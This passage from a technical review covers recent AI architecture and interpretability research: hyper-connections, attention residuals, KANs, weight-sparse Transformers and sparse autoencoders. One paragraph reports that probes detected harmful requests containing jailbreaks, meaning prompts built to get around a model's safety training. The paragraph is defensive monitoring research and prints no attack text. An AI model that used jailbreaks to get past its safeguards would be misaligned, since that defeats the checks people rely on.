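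Whether hyper-connections are worth using depends on the model's width, meaning the number of entries in each token's vector. Moving four streams in and out of memory takes time, even though it requires little arithmetic. Zhang, Qin and colleagues found that mHC lengthened training by 27% at a width of 1,024 but by only 7% at 6,144. In their tests, mHC lowered the loss by about 1.1%. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, achieving the same reduction without mHC would take roughly 25% more compute, which is far more than the 7% slowdown but slightly less than the 27% one. A university group training small models could therefore reasonably reject the design while a large company adopts it.

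### Kimi's attention residuals

Attention residuals, which the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI proposed in March 2026, change the same running sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains the motive. When every layer adds its output with equal weight, each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. Attention residuals instead let each layer decide how much to take from every earlier one. In the form that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, layer l receives

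a_l = Σ_i α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_j)),

where v_0 is the token's starting vector, the other v_i are the outputs of earlier layers, and q_l is a learned vector. The full version stores every earlier output. The block version saves memory by storing one sum for each group of layers.

In the Tencent re-test, the full version lost more than 6 points at both sizes. Zhao and colleagues say their code matches the original line by line, but their formula divides each score by √d, where d is the width of the model. Neither *Depth Memory* nor *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) includes that division when restating Kimi's method. At a width of 2,048, the division makes the scores 45 times smaller, so q_l must grow 45 times as large to produce the same scores. This could have slowed learning, but nobody seems to have tested whether it caused the drop.

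The full version may also be the weaker one. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes Kimi's design as fragile, especially when every layer starts a new sum. The developers of another model had better results with the block version. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a loss about 0.017 lower and gains of about 3 points on a broad knowledge test and 4.9 points on school mathematics. So the re-test is weak evidence against the block version, and the full version still lacks convincing outside confirmation.

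A re-tester can guard against such false negatives by first running the new code in the inventors' setting. If the published gain does not appear there, the code may be wrong. But this check takes a lot of compute. For hyper-connections, it would mean training a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as in Tencent's runs. On the same machine, one run would take about two weeks instead of 16 hours.

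### Gains that small models cannot show

Even a faithful small test can miss a gain that grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT asked how much less compute the methods of 2023 needed than those of 2012 to reach the same performance. They estimate a 3,360-fold saving at the compute budgets of 2023. It is roughly the product of three factors:

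352 (from LSTMs to Transformers) × 3.7 (better division of compute between parameters and data) × 2.6 (everything else they counted).

Because the factors multiply, the MIT team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the first two account for 88% of the progress, and both grow with scale. Switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 budgets. For a small run of 10^16 operations, all the improvements together might cut it by a factor of only 20.

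Most other changes gave less than a twofold saving each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM in small models, but the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold saving. Adding up the gains claimed in individual papers would therefore greatly overstate progress.

The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team took its twofold estimate for mixture-of-experts from other papers instead of testing it. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when the team varied the difference in scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. But the total falls short of an earlier estimate of 22,000, so better data or other changes the team did not count may have contributed.

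The MIT team concludes that a design could even do worse than its baseline in small tests and better in large ones. Small tests can also miss a gain, as they did with Canon layers, whose benefit was indistinguishable from noise until Allen-Zhu trained on far more text. But any inventor whose design fails a small test can say that it needs more scale. That claim is credible only if the gap with the baseline narrows steadily across several sizes. In the 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues, it did not do so for the linear-time Performer.

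### What adoption is evidence of

Mixture-of-experts, SwiGLU, RMS normalization and hyper-connections all preserve attention's ability to pick out a single earlier token, and each can be added to an existing Transformer without redesigning the rest. Linear-time models lost exact recall, and developers of large models mostly brought some attention back. These two traits do not guarantee success, since LayerScale has both and still scored below the baseline in the Tencent re-test.

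Companies that use the same design may not have tested it separately. Raschka describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3, and Mistral 3 Large adopted the V3 architecture too. Three companies' use of the same arrangement of experts may therefore provide little more evidence than one company's experiments. Copying a proven design is sensible when a training run costs millions, but it adds little evidence about each component.

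Even the company that introduces a design may not know which parts are necessary. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the team kept many components after preliminary checks "to minimize risk", which made the architecture relatively complex. The team hopes to reduce future versions to the essentials. The use of mHC in V4 is good evidence that it does no serious harm at that size, but the evidence that it helps comes from the matched comparisons at 27 and 30 billion parameters.

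Hardware also affects which designs spread. Raschka reports that the American startup Arcee AI used fewer, larger experts than DeepSeek because they run faster. ByteDance's own team acknowledged in *Frac-Connections* (2025) that hyper-connections increase memory traffic, and proposed splitting the usual vector into parts instead of adding more streams. Zhang, Qin and colleagues found that their simplified design lengthened training by 22.5% with ordinary code but only 2.4% with code written specially for the chip. *cmHC* (2026), another variant, came with such code for Ascend chips and cut the delay from hyper-connections by up to 44.8%. An equally good design may never spread if its team can't write this kind of code.

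Adoption is more informative when a company publishes its own comparison, as AliceAI's developers did, or changes the design before using it. According to Zhang, Qin and colleagues, the preview of Tencent's Hy4 model uses hyper-connections without the mixing step. A company that was just copying DeepSeek would probably have kept that step. With Hy4, Tencent has also adopted a form of the design that its own researchers had counted among the failures in their re-test.

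## Networks designed to be readable: KANs and weight-sparse Transformers

Mixture-of-experts and hyper-connections get more performance from a computing budget, but they don't make a network easier to understand. Other designs aim to be readable, meaning that a person can work out how the network produces its answers by inspecting its trained parameters. Researchers have tested two such designs in some depth: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs), which replace weights with curves that a person can look at, and weight-sparse Transformers, which set most weights to zero. To show that either design is readable, researchers need to test whether a person can use the parameters to predict and edit the network's behavior, preferably in a model large enough to be useful.

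### Curves on the connections

The plainest kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which also serves as the feed-forward part of a Transformer. With two layers it computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j · σ(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j),

where training adjusts the numbers v, w and b, and σ is a fixed function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed using

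f(x) = Σ_j Φ_j(Σ_i φ_ji(x_i))

instead, where each φ and Φ is a curve whose shape the network learns. Every connection carries a curve in place of a weight, and the nodes only add.

Multiplication shows the difference between KANs and MLPs. A KAN can multiply two numbers with two middle nodes because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The curves in the first layer are straight lines that produce x + y and x − y, and the second layer needs only the parabolas u²/4 and −u²/4. Someone who plots the curves can recognize the parabolas. An MLP with a fixed σ has to approximate them with many small bends, which are much harder to recognize.

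Kolmogorov and Arnold proved that sums and curves of this kind can represent any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region, but the curves in their two-layer form can be too jagged for a network to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed any number of layers and restricted the curves to splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

KANs' inventors claimed that the networks were more accurate than MLPs and easier to interpret, at least on small scientific problems. If the target function can be built from smooth curves, a KAN's error can in theory fall with the fourth power of its parameter count, so doubling the parameters cuts the error to a sixteenth. KANs came close to this rate on functions chosen to meet the condition, and they beat MLPs of equal size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. On 27 textbook physics equations, the two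 did about equally well. The inventors acknowledged that KANs usually trained ten times more slowly than MLPs with the same number of parameters.

In their best-known example, Liu and colleagues predicted a property of mathematical knots called the signature. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy, while an earlier MLP from DeepMind had reached 78% with about 300,000. Soon after the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters reached 80%, so the large difference in size had come from an unnecessarily large baseline. Liu and colleagues added the 60-parameter result to their paper.

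### Equal budgets and a borrowed spline

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs and MLPs with equal parameter counts and again with equal computation. The choice of which to equalize matters because splines require a lot of computation. By the paper's formulas, each connection in a KAN using cubic splines with three intervals has 9 parameters and takes about 204 arithmetic operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an MLP.

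| Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 8 general machine learning datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, 1 tie |
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on 1; the other depends on how budgets are matched |
| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN ahead on 7 |
| 8 formulas, equal computation | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

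The team trained many versions of each design and plotted the best test scores at each size, which favors the design with more versions. If the team ran every combination it lists, it trained 96 KAN configurations and 24 MLP configurations on each image dataset. KANs still lost on those datasets. They also had about twice as many configurations as MLPs on the formulas, so their win there may be slightly exaggerated.

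Yu and colleagues then replaced σ in MLPs with the same kind of spline. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from the splines rather than from placing a separate curve on every connection. Splines hardly helped MLPs on images.

A third claim, that KANs retain what they have learned when trained on new data, also failed on a different task. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five peaks of a simple curve, one after another, and it kept the earlier peaks while an MLP forgot them. Yu and colleagues instead trained both designs to recognize handwritten digits in three batches. Both networks had 0.4 million parameters, and after the third batch the KAN scored 0% on the first two, while the MLP scored 74% and 65%. Changing one part of a KAN's spline leaves distant parts unchanged, which protects old knowledge only when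 new data fall in a different range. Different digits use the same range of pixel values, so new training probably overwrites the same parts of the splines. Liu and colleagues had warned that their result might not extend to realistic problems.

### Mixed results in 2026

Later comparisons differ on whether KANs are more accurate than MLPs. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. If the designs were equally good and the datasets independent, KANs would be more accurate on at least nine about 7% of the time. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the tuned MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, although the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

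*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. In its physics problem, where the goal is low energy, a KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. The gap fell below 0.0001 when the MLP had a better σ and a tuned learning rate, and the winner then depended on whether both designs got equal passes through the data or equal time. KANs were still the safer default because they used parameters more efficiently over part of the size range and tended to succeed more often when both designs got the same number of passes.

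The original team's follow-up, KAN 2.0, focused on scientific discovery. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), it added nodes that multiply their inputs and a compiler that links KANs to symbolic formulas. These could make a KAN easier to read, but they don't address Yu and colleagues' results on images, audio and text.

### Whether the formula is the law

These accuracy comparisons don't test whether people can read a KAN. To turn one into a formula, Liu and colleagues train it with a penalty on unnecessary curves, remove the weak nodes, and replace each remaining curve with a standard function such as a sine or a square. On data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this method recovered the formula with coefficients correct to two decimals.

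The knot data were harder. Mathematicians had already found a short expression that predicted the signature with 83.1% accuracy,

λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²),

where the three symbols are geometric measurements of the knot. A KAN's automatic formula reached 84.0%, but it nested exponentials, sines, a tangent and an arctangent inside one another, and few people could learn anything from it. The team got an expression close to the mathematicians' only by assuming a ratio of polynomials. Since they already knew the answer, this does not show that the method would find an unknown law. They wrote that their search for relations among knot properties had "not discovered anything new yet".

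The formula a user gets from a KAN also depends partly on the user's guesses. In one physics example, the true law contains cosh p, a curve that resembles a parabola near zero. A user who guesses cosh gets a formula with about 97% accuracy, and one who guesses a parabola gets about 95%. At p = 1, cosh p is 1.54 and its parabolic approximation 1 + p²/2 is 1.50. At p = 5 they are 74.2 and 13.5. Testing the formulas beyond the range of the training data would therefore distinguish them much more clearly than comparing their accuracy within it.

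### One weight in a thousand

KANs are readable, if at all, on problems with a few meaningful inputs. Language models do not have such inputs, and their neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allow every weight to be nonzero at first, then gradually reduce the number allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

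The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a simple choice such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by edges, which are single nonzero weights. The program fixed all nodes outside the circuit at their average activity. The circuit then had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

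Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar loss on the training text. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes whether a token is an opening quotation mark and whether it is a double one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, so the model closes the string with the matching mark.

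A circuit for nested lists, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, provided a way to test predictions about the model's behavior. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after 10 tokens a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold can separate them. But after 40 tokens the nested list averages only 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

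The complete model made this mistake on long lists. It also closed two brackets on a flat list when the team put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results are strong because the team predicted the errors from the circuit and then found them in the whole model. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists, so the circuit may have revealed something about both kinds of model.

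The small diagrams leave out a lot, however. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be hard to trace the circuit without examples of the task. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which the team had picked because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some nodes still have several functions, that a small circuit is not necessarily understandable, and that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

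### A replication, and circuits that were not in the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) independently repeated the work. Drori, a fellow in an Anthropic research program, trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on short stories. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as OpenAI had claimed. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

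Drori also found that the search can produce a circuit that the model does not use. He ran it on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, and it found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The search keeps whichever nodes give the right answers, so it can assemble a new solution from the model's parts. In some circuits, individual nodes responded to different things than they had in the full model.

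Drori's clearest example uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 circuits met the target loss. Many had learned the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. On those sentences, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

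Drori concluded that the search method is flawed, but he did not reject sparse training. His searches set the omitted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but it needed about 100 nodes for simple pronouns. A reader of his post suggested a stricter test, in which a faithful circuit should keep working whichever omitted nodes an adversary switches off. The bracket result is less vulnerable to Drori's criticism, because OpenAI's team confirmed its predictions in the complete model.

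Normalization can also make circuits look too small. When a search removes most nodes, the remaining signals weaken, and normalization amplifies them again. Drori found that preventing this amplification made circuits much larger. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, limited the same effect in image-recognition Transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after training. The pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than those of the original dense model. They had far fewer edges, but only because the whole network had far fewer.

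This matters because OpenAI's 16-fold figure counts edges. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so the improvement probably does not come only from counting edges. Unlike OpenAI's models, Zhang's were trained dense and sparsified later, and they kept a much larger share of their weights. His results are therefore evidence against assuming that any sparse network is simpler, but they do not establish how well training with sparse weights works.

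### Describing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program describing when the weight should matter, and the researchers tested the program on other text.

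Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, the description accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the description does not apply should then recover almost nothing. To pass, a description had to account for at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25% of the effect.

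| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity made a reliable description of a weight about six times as likely. This is good independent evidence that sparse models are more readable than dense ones, but even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights lacked a reliable description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, which isn't enough to predict what the weight will do.

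### Edits and useful scale

OpenAI's team tried to make its findings useful for dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their internal states. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal for a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Both edits worked in the predicted direction, but two hand-picked examples do not show how often such edits work or how much they disturb other behavior.

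Scale is the larger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If that ratio held for larger models, a sparse model matching Tencent's 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, which took 16 hours to train, would take between two months and almost two years on the same machine. The team thinks sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a readable model from scratch is a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

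Companies have promoted other readable designs for language models, with much less outside evidence. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which describes Pathway's brain-inspired architecture, credits its own team with both the experiments and the baselines. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model and claims that any token the model generates can be traced to the input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claims that readability improves with size, whereas OpenAI had difficulty keeping larger models readable. No independent evaluation of either claim seems to have been published.

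The main doubt, from a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, is that Guide Labs seems to train the model's internal signals to match labeled concepts, so the labels could look right without much affecting the output. The company's own demonstration, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), partly answers this by suppressing concepts to steer the model away from giving instructions for explosives. A harder test would have outsiders choose concepts at random, write down what suppressing each one should change, and then measure that change and any effect on unrelated answers.

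## Interpretability methods under test: sparse autoencoders and model introspection

Developers have to train KANs and weight-sparse Transformers from scratch, so neither design helps anyone understand a model that already exists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an existing model's internal activity as features people can read, without changing the model. SAEs became one of the most popular tools in interpretability research after 2023, but tests since 2025 have cast doubt on much of the evidence for them. Some researchers also hope that models could report on their own internal activity. Anthropic found some evidence of this in its Claude models, but an attempt to repeat the result on a large open model failed.

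### Rewriting activity as a short list of features

At each layer, a Transformer represents a token as a vector of numbers, called its activations. Like the neurons of a dense model, each number tends to mix several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents each concept as a direction and adds up the few that apply to the current token,

x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

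where the f_j are the directions and most of the a_j are zero. This allows a model to represent far more concepts than the vector has entries.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both b vectors to minimize the average of

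‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many features at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, might rewrite 2,304 activations as 73,728 features, with about 160 of them active for a typical token.

Suppose x is (1, 1) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two can rebuild x with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favors it. If the first two directions stand for salt and pepper, an SAE trained on recipes may learn a single feature for the pair, even if the model treats them separately. The training objective rewards short descriptions and doesn't measure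 whether the model uses the features.

To label a feature, researchers show a language model the texts that most activate the feature and ask for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Early SAEs had features with simple meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and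 colleagues, 2024) reported a variant with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The most ambitious hope, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later described it, was that SAE features capture a canonical set of true concepts inside the model. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so every test of this hope is indirect.

### High scores without learning

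One indirect test is whether the interpretability score falls when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The randomized versions scored clearly lower only in the smaller models.

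As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the randomized models did so well because even a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time, which lets an SAE find a feature for "Tuesday" that is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features from randomized models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from deeper layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as features for abstract concepts would. SAEs therefore seem to capture something that training adds, but a high average score is weak evidence of this because an SAE can get a similar score on a randomized model.

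In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted what the SAE could learn. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

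A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well here without finding most directions, because the most common 9% account for about 59% of all appearances. But rarity doesn't fully explain why directions were missed. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

The team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with feature directions that started at random values and could move only a little. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

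These near-ties are less damaging to SAEs than they seem, because the random directions could still change during training. Each one had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at a right angle to a concept could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the team fixed the directions completely, the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the fact-editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. SAEs that learn their directions therefore do score higher on reconstruction and editing.

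The single-feature detection test hardly distinguishes trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from versions with fixed or random parts. In one setting, trained and completely fixed directions both scored 0.70, and an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65; guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

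### Simple probes detect concepts better

If SAE features are a model's concepts, a few should be enough to detect a concept, even with little data. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labeled examples how to weight the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

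The researchers simulated an engineer who tries five ordinary methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, to avoid choosing winners after seeing the test results. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the engineer's options improved results on new data. On average it did not, even when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. SAE probes also failed to beat ordinary probes when some training labels were wrong or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

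One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences mentioning living rooms with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The feature did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all, although its label suggests that it should work in both languages.

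The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%. Once the ordinary probes could use it too, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

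The Google DeepMind team chose a useful task, detecting harmful requests, some containing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The team trained its probes on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on others. Linear probes were almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

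In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they would lower the priority of SAE research, partly because of these results. The negative result is more credible because they had released a large collection of SAEs themselves and had little reason to want it. However, it is not fully independent of the 113-task study, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

These results count against SAEs as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features are real concepts. Harmful intent may not be one concept in the model. If so, an SAE could correctly represent it as many features, while a linear probe blends them. The SAE also loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did worse on new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations.

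### Asking works better than steering

Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model by amplifying a feature, as Anthropic did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and concept detection, using 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

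| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference-in-means is a very simple method. It takes the average activations for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs on both tasks, even though the 500 concepts came from SAE feature labels.

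Selecting SAE features using labeled examples, rather than the features' own labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that the SAE had a useful feature for most concepts, but selecting by label picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels. However, the features that improved detection did not improve steering.

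In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation: the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effect on the output. They report that choosing features by their influence on the output closes most of the gap with other methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The best-matching features steered the model almost as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. However, the LoRA score came from *AxBench*, which used a different list of concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new list, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have too.

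Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a hard baseline to match because developers train models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. Others are still looking for better ways to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best ones for steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues found that the angles between feature directions partly predict how strongly a user must amplify a feature to get an effect. In one model they tested, however, the angles predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

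### Searching for concepts nobody has named

There is little evidence so far that better training methods improve SAEs' performance on real tasks, though defenders of SAEs sometimes point to these methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher has already named, and many other methods exist for such concepts. An SAE can list concepts nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in a headline predict clicks, and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

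The distinction fits the published results, though its proponents drew it after the negative results appeared. It is also a smaller claim than the original hope. A feature that predicts clicks on headlines is useful whether or not it corresponds to a concept the model uses. That correspondence does matter in the poem example, because the researchers want to know what the model itself is computing.

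SAEs have helped researchers make modest discoveries, such as flaws in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a collection of human and AI-written texts in which one SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a period and the human texts with a space. A linear probe would have revealed the same flaw, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. Smith and colleagues also used an SAE to find formatting flaws in their data, but thought they could plausibly have found them without one, given more time.

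Auditing a model for unwanted goals or biases is a more ambitious use. The auditor does not know in advance what they are, so a method that lists concepts is attractive. Both Peng, Movva and colleagues and the DeepMind team see potential in this use. But DeepMind's SAE lost information about harmful intent, so an auditor who finds no suspicious feature cannot conclude that the model is safe. Finding a suspicious feature is more useful, because the auditor can change it and see how the model's behavior changes.

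*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that features are more than artifacts. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differing only in their random seed learn different features, and that broad features split into narrower ones as an SAE grows. The new theory predicts that if a model has basic concepts, a small SAE will learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones.

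The team tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector instead of generating text. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data.

This is good evidence that many features are stable, but it does not show that the models use them. Stable features could also reflect patterns in the text that even an untrained network would preserve. Repeating the test on models with random parameters, as Heap and colleagues did for interpretability scores, would help distinguish the two explanations.

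In late 2026, SAEs are still an active research topic, but researchers expect less of them than they once did. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend the method, write that the early optimism has faded. A prompt or a linear probe is usually better for working with known concepts. SAEs can suggest what to investigate when the concepts are unknown, but the features they suggest need separate tests.

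### Planting a concept and asking about it

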